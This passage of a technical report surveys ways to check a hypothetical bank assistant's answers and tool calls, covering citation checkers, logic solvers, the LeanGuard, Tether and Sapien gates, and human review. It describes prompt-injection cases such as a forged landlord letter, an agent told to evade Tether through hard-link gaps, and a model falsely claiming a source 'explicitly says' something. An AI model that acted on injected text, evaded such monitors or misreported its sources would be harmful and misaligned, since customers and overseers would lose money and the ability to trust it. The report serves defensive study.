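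| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Claims fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In one case, Claude Opus 5 advised a patient to take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. Its supporting quotation covered the aspirin and the dose but didn't mention the twelfth week. A gate that required full support from the quotation would have blocked nearly 63% of this model's claims, although the guideline sections the model had read contained evidence for most of them. Searching for a better quotation before blocking a claim would prevent many of these blocks.

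The judge agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 claims, although both annotators had helped write the paper. Zhang and colleagues point out that a supported claim may still be medically wrong, for example because the guideline is out of date.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) measures more directly how often the checkers themselves fail. It tested fourteen model configurations on judging whether a cited court case supported a statement. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models caught 93 to 100% of the errors. When Verma changed only the page number, they caught 37 to 61% in court opinions and 52 to 83% in lawyers' briefs. The table shows the wrong-page results for court opinions, with the original prompt and with a stricter one that told the model to check the page for the exact claim and any quoted words.

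| Model | Miss rate, original and stricter prompt | False-block rate, original and stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.5%, 48.5% | 4.1%, 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7%, 32.3% | 11.0%, 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 40.2%, 26.8% | 13.1%, 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 39.4%, 22.5% | 34.9%, 49.3% |

The stricter prompt also made every model flag more correct citations. The true miss rates may be somewhat lower than these, because a randomly chosen page sometimes supports the statement.

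A text search would have caught many of the errors that GPT-5 missed. In one, a brief quoted a court on the need to read statements in context, but the altered citation led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, and its answer stated that the page "explicitly says" something similar. In 92% of the errors it missed in passages with quotations, the quoted words were not on the cited page. The bank should therefore check quotations with code before it sends anything to a model.

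Checkers catch more errors when they can look things up, but they still make many mistakes. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested an agent on 1,300 excerpts from briefs with planted errors. The agent caught far more errors than systems without tools, but the best model's F1 was only 68.8%, and misrepresented content remained the hardest error to detect.

Specialist training has mixed effects. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* splits answers into single facts and checks each against medical guidelines. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, had a sensitivity (the share of target cases a test detects) of 83%, compared with 46% for its general counterpart. In a pair of larger models, the general one had the higher sensitivity, at 61% compared with 33% for the medical one.

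### Translating rules into logic

A source check relies on a model's opinion about each claim. A logical check has a model translate the claim into a formula, and a conventional program then works out whether the formula follows from the rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells this as Automated Reasoning checks. Its researchers An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the procedure:

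1. A language model splits the rule document into passages and translates each into variables and logical rules. Software merges variables that mean the same thing.
2. An expert reads the rules, as formulas or in structured English, runs test questions and corrects mistakes.
3. When the assistant answers a customer, three language models each translate the question and answer into premises, which are the facts of the case, and a conclusion.
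4. A solver compares the translations. If too few of them agree, the result is "translation ambiguous".
5. Otherwise the solver tests the conclusion against the rules and premises.

The expert's review is optional in the software, but a high-stakes application shouldn't skip it. To help with it, the service produces a report that links each rule to the statements it came from, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*

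The solver looks for values of the variables that make a set of formulas true together, or proves that none exist. To show that a conclusion follows, it adds the opposite of the conclusion to the rules and premises. If no values fit, the conclusion must be true. With M for the rules, P for the premises and C for the conclusion, the main results are:

| Result | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
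| Valid | M and P imply C | The conclusion must be true |
| Invalid | M and P imply not-C | The conclusion must be false |
| Satisfiable | M and P imply neither | The conclusion is undetermined |
| Impossible | M implies not-P | The premises contradict the rules |

### An insurance example

Suppose the bank also sells home insurance. The policy pays for water damage if a pipe burst suddenly and the customer reported the damage within 30 days, and otherwise it doesn't pay. A customer writes that a pipe in her kitchen burst suddenly and asks whether she is covered. The assistant replies, "Yes, you are covered, because the pipe burst suddenly."

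The translation needs three variables. "Sudden" and "covered" are true or false, and "days" is the number of days between the damage and the report.

M: covered ↔ (sudden ∧ days ≤ 30), and days ≥ 0

P: sudden

C: covered

The symbol ↔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and". The solver first looks for a case that fits the rules and the premise but in which the customer is not covered. It finds one:

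sudden = true, days = 45, covered = false

The conclusion therefore doesn't follow. The solver then looks for a case in which she is covered, and finds that too:

sudden = true, days = 10, covered = true

Since both are possible, the result is "satisfiable". The software returns the two cases to the assistant. They differ in the number of days, so the assistant revises its answer to "You are covered if you reported the damage within 30 days."

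The premise is now sudden ∧ days ≤ 30. The solver again searches for a case in which the customer is not covered. It finds none, because the rule makes "covered" true whenever both conditions hold, so the revised answer is valid. If the customer had said she reported the damage after 45 days and the assistant had still answered yes, the result would have been "invalid".

AWS's service returns these findings but doesn't block anything, so the bank has to program the gate itself. It could send valid answers, have the assistant revise satisfiable and invalid ones, and pass the rest to an employee. An and colleagues tried such revisions on customer-facing rules from six businesses. After three rounds, the share of answers that the check classified as valid rose from 9% to 46%.

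Each revision also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. A separate test, with up to ten rounds, included 14 questions that could not be answered from the source document. The check approved an answer to one of them, while an ensemble of language-model judges approved answers to nine.

### Amazon's accuracy claim and the paper's results

When the service became generally available, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the 99% figure. The closest number in the researchers' paper is 99.4%, but it measures what they call soundness:

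soundness = 1 − wrong answers approved ÷ all decisions

The test checked 563 question-answer pairs three times each, giving 1,689 decisions. The answer was correct in 1,131 of these and incorrect in 558. The check approved ten of the incorrect answers, or 0.6% of all decisions, but a check that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. This one approved only 169 of the correct answers (14.9%), and its accuracy, the share of its decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

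In the table, an answer counts as stopped if the check did not find it valid.

| Check | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, three translations that agree | 1.8% | 85.1% |
| AWS, one translation | 4.8% | 72.0% |
| Language-model judges, three votes that agree | 5.4% | 67.6% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 21.1% | 13.7% |

The researchers defend the low approval rate by arguing that, in a regulated business, a wrong approval does more harm than a revision or a referral to an employee. That is reasonable for insurance cover if the bank has enough employees to handle the referrals. The table doesn't show whether the solver is better than an equally strict judge, because no judge in the test was as strict. Of the 179 approved answers, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18.

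The test used rules that no expert had reviewed. In a separate case study on Ryanair's refund rules, several hours of expert work raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. But that test had only 18 wrong answers, so the result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15%. The experts had also used some of the test questions while revising the rules.

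The check is also slow, taking 5 to 15 seconds on average because it needs several model calls. It requires the complete answer, which rules out streaming.

### Where errors remain

The solver's proof is exact, but it covers only the formulas, which a language model wrote. If the model had translated the insurance rule with "or" in place of "and", a sudden burst alone would be enough for cover. The solver would correctly prove the assistant's first answer valid under that formula, and the customer would receive a false promise.

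The main example in the Amazon paper depends on a similar choice. A park charges seniors a reduced fee, sells credits at a discount and adds a 10% tax to "the final expense". A chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 is not enough to get in. Two Claude models from 2025 agreed with the chatbot, but the solver found that buying credits brings the cost down to about $35.34. That figure assumes that the tax applies to what the visitor actually spends. If it applied to the full fee before credits, the cheapest ticket would be $35.75 and the chatbot would be right. The solver's result doesn't show which reading the park intended.

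Rule documents also put exceptions far from the rules they modify. An early section of Ryanair's denies refunds to passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated, and a later section grants refunds to those denied boarding. The first translation treated both rules as absolute, so a question about a passenger denied boarding returned "impossible", which at least alerted the researchers to the conflict.

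Research outside Amazon has found similar problems. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates requirements into a logic of events over time, discarded 48% of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. For driving law, its main obstacle was a lack of basic terms for expressing the rules. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found that differences between repeated translations of the same medical-device requirement expose ambiguity in it.

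The translation of the customer's message can also be wrong. If she writes that the pipe had dripped for months before it burst, someone has to decide whether the burst was "sudden". Using three translations instead of one reduced wrong approvals in Amazon's test from 27 to 10, but this can't catch a mistake that all three models make.

Finally, the rules may have no variable for a fact that matters. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The check may find this valid if the rules mention doctor's notes but have no variable for whether a note is genuine. It could also approve a promise of cover to a customer who deliberately broke her own pipe if the insurance rules never mention deliberate damage.

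## Checking tool calls before they run

The assistant can revise a wrong answer before the customer sees it, but a transfer usually cannot be corrected once made. The gate therefore has to allow or block the tool call before the payment system acts. Because it must decide this early, even a well-built gate can enforce only some rules.

### Enforceable and unenforceable rules

The bank's cap is a safety property, meaning a rule that is always broken at a definite moment. The customer breaks the cap with the transfer that takes the day's total above $1,000, and nothing she does later changes that. The rule "a confirmation eventually follows every payment" is not a safety property. Even after a year without a confirmation, one could still arrive, so we can never be certain that the rule has been broken.

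Theorem 1 in Ray's paper states that a gate can enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can tell, from its memory and the facts it can look up, whether the actions so far contain a breach. Enforcing a rule here means never letting a breach through and never blocking or altering an action in a sequence that complies with the rule. Without the second requirement, a gate could enforce the cap by blocking every transfer.

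Half of the proof shows how to build the gate, which keeps track of past actions and blocks any action that would complete a breach. The other half considers a rule that is not a safety property. Some endless sequence of actions breaks such a rule, although every beginning of that sequence could still continue in a way that follows it. The gate can't block at any point, because it might be interrupting a compliant sequence, so it allows every action and therefore the breach.

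Under the confirmation rule, the gate can't determine whether to allow even the first payment, because it has the same information whether or not the customer will confirm. Ray proves that neither random decisions nor replacing the payment with another action solves this problem. An older type of monitor, the edit automaton, can enforce the rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives, but only if the payment can wait.

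The bank can instead require the customer's confirmation before the payment, which is a stricter rule that a gate can enforce. A deadline such as "The customer confirms within 24 hours" would help less. It does define when the rule is broken, but a gate can only block proposed actions, so it can't prevent the customer from missing the deadline.

The theorem's second condition concerns memory and facts. The gate needs a running total per recipient per day to enforce the cap, and a judge to decide what an email contains to enforce the personal-data rule. The theorem assumes that the judge's decisions are correct.

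Even enforceable rules can be hard to check for mistakes in advance. Suppose the bank wants to know whether a set of rules can ever block anything. Ray shows that no program can answer this for every rule set if the rules may use two totals that can rise and fall and may test whether each is zero. If totals only rise and each is compared only with a fixed limit, a program can always answer it. The cap and the revocation rule meet these conditions. If refunds reduce the day's total, the gate can still enforce the cap, but Ray's guarantee that the rules can be checked no longer applies.

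### How LeanGuard decides

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, present a gate for rules about an agent's present and past actions. They write the rules in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The gate works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an ordinary tool call. The surrounding software intercepts it before it reaches the tool and treats all of it as untrusted.
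2. LeanGuard gathers evidence from trusted records, namely a snapshot of the database and its own journal of earlier events.
3. It evaluates three kinds of rule. A permit places the call in a class of allowed actions, a requirement adds a condition that must hold, and a forbid blocks the call outright.
4. If the rules admit the call, LeanGuard records a reservation in its journal and then runs the tool. Otherwise it denies the call and can tell the agent which rules failed, with a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm".

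LeanGuard never counts text in a tool's output as evidence. If the landlord's letter contains the sentence "The customer has already approved this transfer", the agent may treat it as true, but LeanGuard checks its own records for a confirmation. Each confirmation covers one exact action and can be used only once.

The reservation solves the earlier problem of two $200 transfers in one turn, because LeanGuard counts the first before it checks the second. If the first transfer times out and nobody knows whether it went through, the reservation stays in place and LeanGuard doesn't retry automatically.

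Rules can refer to the past through three operators. ONCE is true if an event happened earlier, such as the customer logging in. PREVIOUS is true if a condition held at the last relevant event. SINCE is true if a condition has held continuously since an earlier event, for example if the customer has not revoked access since she granted it. Rule authors can limit each operator to a time window, or to events involving one customer or account. None of the operators can refer to future events, so they cannot express a rule like "a confirmation eventually follows".

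LeanGuard combines the rules that apply to a call in one formula:

allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ ∧ …) ∧ no errors

Here p stands for permits, r for requirements and f for forbids. The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". LeanGuard allows a call exactly when at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds and every evaluation runs without error.

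Suppose the bank writes three rules for transfers. The first permits them, the second requires that today's total plus the new amount be at most $1,000, and the third forbids them once the customer has revoked access. The customer has already sent the recipient $600 today.

| Proposed transfer | Permit | Cap requirement | Revocation forbid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | Holds | Fails, since 600 + 700 = 1,300 | Does not hold | Deny |
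| $400 | Holds | Holds, since 600 + 400 = 1,000 | Does not hold | Allow |
| $100, after she revoked access | Holds | Holds, since 600 + 100 = 700 | Holds | Deny |
| $100, with an unreadable revocation record | Holds | Holds, since 600 + 100 = 700 | Error | Deny |

In the last row, LeanGuard can't read the record, so it blocks the transfer. The formula treats errors separately because it negates each forbid, and counting an unreadable record as "not revoked" would help to authorise the transfer.

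After denying the $700 transfer, LeanGuard can report that the cap requirement failed, and the agent can propose a different call. Sankar and colleagues also built a search that looks for a correction without the language model. It tries up to 32 similar calls and returns the first one it can prove the rules allow. Here it could propose $400, but a landlord owed $700 may not accept part of the rent. The rule author therefore has to specify which changes preserve the customer's intention.

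### What LeanGuard prevented and what it cost

Sankar and colleagues first tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. Agents built on five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted the same 278 tasks in three settings.

| Setting | Forbidden calls executed | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | At least 33 | 72.7% |
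| LeanGuard, denial without explanation | 0 | 68.9% |
| LeanGuard, denial with feedback | 0 | 70.9% |

The zeros follow from the design, because a call counts as forbidden exactly when LeanGuard's own rules deny it. They confirm that the gate works as intended but give no evidence that the rules are right. Without the gate, forbidden calls took effect in 28 of 1,390 episodes, or about 2%. The true number may be higher, because the records of those runs don't show whether customers had consented.

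The fall in task success with unexplained denials is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller fall with feedback could be. The losses were concentrated in the shop, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with feedback, while it rose slightly in the other two businesses. Some of the loss may come from a LeanGuard rule that let agents modify each order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy. This rule was involved in 158 denials.

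Feedback reduced how often agents repeated a denied call unchanged, from 30% of denials to 22%. With feedback, agents later met the missing requirement and carried out the action in 9.1% of cases, compared with 5.5% without it. Many of the other denied actions could never have been allowed, such as cancelling a ticket that the airline's rules make non-refundable.

Sankar and colleagues tested the automatic search only on recorded denials. Of 1,613 denials, 252 were due to a wrong value in the call, and the search found a provably admissible correction for 88 of these, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most corrections changed a refund's destination to the original payment method. It is unclear how often agents or customers would accept them in live use.

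The second benchmark, DTap, tests agents against attacks. Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read the customer's records and public data, but not to change anything. Direct attacks, in which the harmful instruction comes in the prompt, succeeded in 57.9% of cases without LeanGuard and 5.9% with it. The success rate of attacks hidden in the data fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because an agent without permission to write can't book a flight or place a trade.

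About half of the harmless tasks that failed because of LeanGuard were medical cases in which it refused to register the patient. Excluding medical tasks, the success rate on harmless tasks still fell from 60.2% to 24.3%. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely require changes, that rate stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

These results mostly show the effect of taking away an agent's authority. The bank needs to know how well LeanGuard would separate good transfers from bad ones if the agent were allowed to make both, and the results don't measure that. Some attacks also need no forbidden call, since in all 289 that succeeded despite LeanGuard, the harm was in the agent's text, such as a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis.

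### What the proof assumes

Sankar and colleagues prove that LeanGuard's program returns "allow" exactly when the formula holds, for every policy and every possible history. Lean checks the proof once, when the engineers build the policy, so it adds no delay to individual calls. The proof rules out a large class of programming errors, such as a SINCE operator that looks at the wrong event. It protects the bank's customers only if three further conditions hold.

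The rules must be correct and complete, and Lean can't detect a missing one. A language model drafted the τ²-bench rules from written policies and people corrected them, producing 45 rules in 583 lines of code. These cover only the parts of the policies that software can enforce on tool calls. A language model used as a judge flagged 88 episodes with LeanGuard and feedback as violations, although LeanGuard had allowed every call in them. Some of the judge's objections were mistaken, but others identified requirements missing from the rules. One was a limit on the total data customers could add to a mobile plan, similar to the bank's cap.

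LeanGuard needs accurate, up-to-date records. If the payment system reports transfers an hour late, LeanGuard adds the new amount to an outdated total. In the τ²-bench tests, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly, for example by omitting the customer's payment limit. LeanGuard then allowed the call, which complied with its rules but went against the customer's wishes.

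Finally, the gate needs complete mediation, because the proof has nothing to say about a script that reaches the payment system by another route.

### Who writes the rules and what the gate remembers

Other designs differ in who writes the policy and what the gate keeps in memory. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tracks sensitive data as it moves between files. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a new policy for every task. The table compares these with LeanGuard, the Redpanda proxy described earlier, and two other systems, AgentSpec and CaMeL.

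| System | Who writes the policy | What it can remember |
|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | People, starting from a language model's draft | Earlier events in its journal |
| Redpanda's proxy, built on Cedar | The data's owner, with further limits from the agent's builder | Nothing itself, but other systems can supply facts with each call |
| AgentSpec | The developer | Nothing between calls, according to Sistla and colleagues |
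| Tether | A language model and engineers, in repeated rounds of testing | How sensitive each file is, and what the agent has read |
| Sapien | A language model, for each task | The calls and results of the current task |
| CaMeL | A language model, as a plan for each request | Where data came from and where it may go |

#### Fixed rules for single calls

Cedar is a language for rules that permit or forbid an action on a resource. It has no memory of its own, so each decision depends only on the facts that accompany the request. This makes the rules easier to analyse. The Cedar Analysis tool can find rules that conflict, rules that have no effect and rule sets that deny everything. It can't check whether the rules match what the organisation wanted.

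Millstone and colleagues use Cedar for what they call out-of-band policy enforcement, meaning that the decision happens outside the agent's reasoning. Their proxy applies two levels of policy. The owner of the data limits what any agent may do, and the builder of a particular agent can only tighten those limits. For example, the bank's payments department could allow transfers of up to $1,000, and the team behind the rent assistant could lower this to $800 but not raise it. This suits a large organisation because the payments department doesn't have to trust every team that builds an agent.

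In the test described earlier, the proxy prevented almost all failures, but agents completed fewer tasks. Removing records can also still leave clues. In one trial, an agent inferred something about the hidden data from the number of records left after filtering.

AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a bank could write a rule that runs on any transfer, checks whether the recipient is new and, if so, stops the transfer. Another system, Progent, also restricts individual tool calls, and a language model can rewrite its rules as the agent works. When Sankar and colleagues ran Progent on τ²-bench, forbidden calls took effect in 2.6% of episodes, compared with 2.0% without a gate, a difference that could be due to chance. Task success fell from 72.7% to 66.9%. The comparison favours LeanGuard, because LeanGuard's rules defined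 what was forbidden. Still, the results suggest that rules for single calls fail to catch many breaches that depend on earlier events. Most violations under Progent were actions taken in the wrong order or at the wrong time, such as changing a phone line before identifying the customer.

### Following data through scripts

A tool call like "transfer $400 to this account" shows its effect in its arguments, but a command that runs a script doesn't. LeanGuard stopped 2,728 general shell commands in the DTap tests because it couldn't determine what they would do. Tether, which its developers built for agents that write and run code, deals with this by running each command provisionally:

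1. Tether runs the command on top of a disposable layer, so that changes to files don't reach the real ones. A proxy holds any network requests.
2. It records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a server.
3. It translates these into simpler actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that file", and checks each one against the policy.
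4. It keeps the changes to files only if the policy allows all the actions. It forwards a held network request if the policy allows everything that the command has done up to that point.

The policy depends on labels. Suppose a file of customers' debts is labelled "sensitive" and a status report is labelled "public", and only public files may leave the bank. The agent uploads the report, which Tether allows. It then copies the debts into the report, and Tether changes the report's label to "sensitive". If the agent then repeats the same upload command, Tether blocks it. A gate that checked only the command would have to allow both uploads or block both. The labels also follow data through any number of temporary files.

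System calls don't show exactly which data a program used. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data from the first as having moved to the second. This is cautious, but it can block safe actions. For example, a search through every file on a machine counts as reading all the secret ones, even if the agent never sees their contents.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two programming and system administration benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and 74 (4.7%) of the 1,590 harmless runs. They also tested Auto Mode, the language-model reviewer in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 5. It blocked 91.6% of the attacks and 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given Tether's rules in writing, it blocked only 3.5% of the harmless runs but missed more than a tenth of the attacks.

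Tether's perfect score covers only the 344 attacks in which it could trace and interpret every action. This excludes attacks that used databases or background programs, though stricter rules can block those channels entirely. It also excludes harm that depends on the meaning of what the agent writes, such as malicious changes to a file it is allowed to edit. Such cases made up 28% of runs on one benchmark and 22% on the other. The researchers also improved the rules, with a language model's help, by trying them on benchmark runs, so Tether may do less well on attacks that differ from those in the benchmarks.

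An adversarial test gave some independent evidence. The researchers told an agent to get past Tether on ten tasks, and at first 40% of its attempts succeeded. The researchers found gaps in the tracing, such as its failure to handle hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of fixes, no attempts succeeded. The main practical drawback is that the tracing program slowed the experiments considerably, and the researchers suggest replacing it with a faster one.

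Tether also lets engineers prove general statements about a policy, such as that no sequence of allowed actions can send data labelled "secret" to an outside server. Like LeanGuard's proof, these proofs depend on correct inputs, here the labels and the translation from system calls to actions. Tether's rule language can compare labels and look up names in lists, so it would help the bank stop data leaks by agents that run code. The bank would need another gate for the cap because the language can't add amounts.

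### A new policy for each task

Fixed rules have to cover every legitimate request, which often makes them too broad. For example, a rule that allows transfers so that the agent can send refunds also allows a theft when the customer has only asked for a summary of her messages. Sapien limits the agent's permissions to the current task. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy from the customer's request and the tools' documentation. The model isn't given any letters, emails or web pages at this stage, so instructions hidden in them can't influence the policy.

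A Sapien policy describes permitted sequences of calls. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy can require the agent to read the list of transactions first and then make one transfer, to a sender and for an amount that appear in last week's entries. A simple list of permitted tools would have to include the transfer tool, so a hijacked agent could send any amount to anyone.

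Some requests don't specify what the agent will have to do. If the customer writes "do the tasks on my to-do list", the first policy lets the agent only fetch the list. Sapien then writes further rules for the tasks on it. Policies can also use a language model for a narrow check, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. If an attacker gets that model to approve a bad email, the email still has to meet the other conditions, such as the fixed recipient.

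Tiffany and colleagues measured security without running live attacks. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and could fool any model that read untrusted text, then checked whether the policy would allow any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. The test is demanding, but it assumes that the model writing the policy is honest and uncompromised.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks ruled out by a list of tools | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
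|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32% | 65% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 23–35% | 63–85% |

The advantage over a list of tools is largest on Toolathlon, where tasks are longer and the attacker needs tools that the task also needs. The bank's situation is similar, since a thief wants to use the same transfer tool as the customer. Most of the attacks that Sapien allowed depended on the content of a message or file.

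Sapien had little effect on task success. On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than without a policy, and on Toolathlon the difference was at most four percentage points with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It had a larger effect on running time. An average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 seconds without it, mainly because writing the policy takes time. On the longer Toolathlon tasks, the average rose 24%, from 548 to 679 seconds. A customer who asks for her balance won't want to wait a minute while a model writes rules, so the bank might use this method only for requests that involve payments.

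Mistakes in the generated policies are a greater concern, because no person reviews them before use. In one AgentDojo task, a customer wanted to change a rent "standing order". The test system had stored it as a one-time payment, so a language-model check rejected the legitimate change. In another case, the policy specified which payment the agent could edit but not who should receive the money, so an attacker could have redirected it.

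A policy written for one task also can't enforce the daily cap, because it expires with the task and has no record of what the customer sent earlier. Sapien also doesn't check whether the customer's own request is allowed, even if she asks for a transfer far above the limit. The bank should therefore keep fixed rules for the cap and the revocation, and require each call to pass both those rules and the task's policy. An error by the model that writes the policy could then block a legitimate transfer or fail to narrow the agent's authority, but it couldn't raise the cap.

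### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL also uses a language model that works from the trusted request, but it gives the agent less freedom. The model writes a plan that fixes the steps in advance, and untrusted data can't add steps. CaMeL also tags the data with restrictions, called capabilities, on where it may go.

For the rent request, the plan might be to read the landlord's letter, take the account number from it, make the transfer and send the landlord a confirmation. If the letter also contained a hidden instruction to send the customer's bank statements to an unfamiliar address, the system would not follow it, because the plan has no such step. The capabilities could also keep her account details out of the confirmation.

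Fixing the plan in advance makes the assistant less flexible. According to Tiffany and colleagues, CaMeL supports only tasks that follow from a single request, and the plan itself has to carry out the task. If the assistant reads in the letter that the rent has changed and needs to ask the customer about it, a fixed plan may have no step for that. Sapien lets the agent choose among many permitted routes, and its developers suggest that CaMeL's restrictions on data could complement it.

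The published results aren't enough to rank these systems. Sankar and colleagues attacked comparatively small models, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded programming work, and Tiffany and colleagues analysed policies without live attacks. None of them ran AgentSpec or CaMeL on the same tasks.

All of these gates would also have trouble catching a forged letter from the landlord. The customer has asked the assistant to pay the account in the letter, so a transfer to that account follows her request and matches the source she named, and it stays under the cap. CaMeL can record that the account number came from the letter, and LeanGuard can require a confirmation before any payment to a new account. But someone still has to check whether the landlord changed banks, for example by calling him on a number the customer already had.

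## Human review

An employee handles any case that the gate can't settle from its rules and records, such as one that requires calling the landlord. The protection she adds depends largely on what her screen shows and how many other cases are waiting.

### Three arrangements

The strictest arrangement requires human approval before each consequential action. The gate holds the transfer until an employee approves it. The employee needs to see the effect in plain words, such as "Pay $900 to an account this customer has never paid, taken from an attached letter." *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends also showing how hard the action is to undo and why the agent proposed it, and letting the reviewer modify the action as well as approve or reject it.

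The screen should show the bank's records before the agent's reasons, because the agent could persuade the reviewer to make a wrong decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the same reason for hiding the agent's own prose from the classifier that reviews its actions. Raw commands are also a poor basis for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports, and in 31 of them the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

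A bank transfer can usually wait minutes or hours for review, but not past the day the payment is due. If no reviewer responds, the transfer should not go through, and the bank should tell the customer that the payment has not been sent. When Claude Code runs without a user present, it likewise defaults to denying calls that need approval unless an existing rule or hook allows them, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

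Reviewing a batch before release suits work that can wait until morning, such as confirmation emails drafted overnight. An employee reads each draft next to the customer's message and the relevant records, corrects it if necessary and releases it. If nobody reviews the batch, nothing is sent and urgent items could sit unread, so the software should put those first and pass them to someone else after a fixed time. Reading only a sample saves time but protects individual customers poorly. If 5 of 500 emails break the personal-data rule and the employee reads 50 at random, she has a 59% chance of seeing none of the five.

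A person supervising with power to stop watches the assistant as it acts, without approving each action first. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, this way with 100 patients of a Boston primary care practice. A physician followed every chat live on a shared screen and had to stop it if someone was in immediate danger, the chatbot seriously distressed the patient, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to end it. After the chat, the physician corrected any errors with the patient. No physician had to stop a chat, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

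The bank can't easily correct a completed transfer, and a transfer that takes one second gives a supervisor no time to react. By default, the assistant also carries on if the supervisor leaves the room, which is dangerous. The software should therefore regularly ask the supervisor to confirm that she is watching, and pause the assistant if she doesn't respond.

### What the alerts cost in staff

In the earlier example, a check on a million daily actions raised about 10,100 alerts, of which 95 were real violations. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes

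10,100 × 2 minutes = 20,200 minutes ≈ 337 hours

a day, or 42 reviewers working eight hours without a break. Each reviewer would decide about 240 cases a day, only two or three of them real violations. Two minutes may also be optimistic. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, gives an average of 4.5 minutes for a clinician to edit one draft in simulation. At that pace the bank would need 95 reviewers.

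The bank could raise the threshold. Suppose this cuts the false-block rate from 1% to 0.1% but raises the miss rate from 5% to 20%. The check then raises about 1,080 alerts a day, 80 of them real, which four or five reviewers can handle. The gate misses 15 more violations a day, but the bank may still stop more in total. If 42 hurried reviewers recognise 60% of the real violations they see, they stop 57. If the smaller team recognises 80% because a larger share of its alerts are real, it stops 64. The bank therefore has to choose the threshold based on how the gate and its reviewers perform together.

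The bank can also escalate only irreversible actions. If these make up one in twenty of the original alerts, about 505 remain, which is roughly 17 hours of work for two reviewers. For the rest, the gate can block the action and let the agent try another approach. Claude Code's auto mode does this, so a false block usually leads to one retry and takes none of an employee's time. The bank has to define "irreversible" carefully, because an employee can change a customer's address back, but a new card may already have gone to the wrong house.

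### Google's guardrailed AMIE

Supervising every conversation live takes a lot of clinicians' time. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how a general practitioner must rate every reply from Mo, the health company Alan's chatbot, within 15 minutes. The paper tests an alternative that lets the physician review the case later.

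Guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE) asks about the patient's symptoms and history but may not offer an individual diagnosis or treatment advice. A separate model screens each reply for such advice and revises it up to three times. After the conversation, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and then either sends the message or requests a follow-up consultation.

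Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold individual advice. The researchers recruited 20 early-career physicians, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Another 20 physicians, with more experience, reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted each conversation. Independent physicians then rated the results.

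| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
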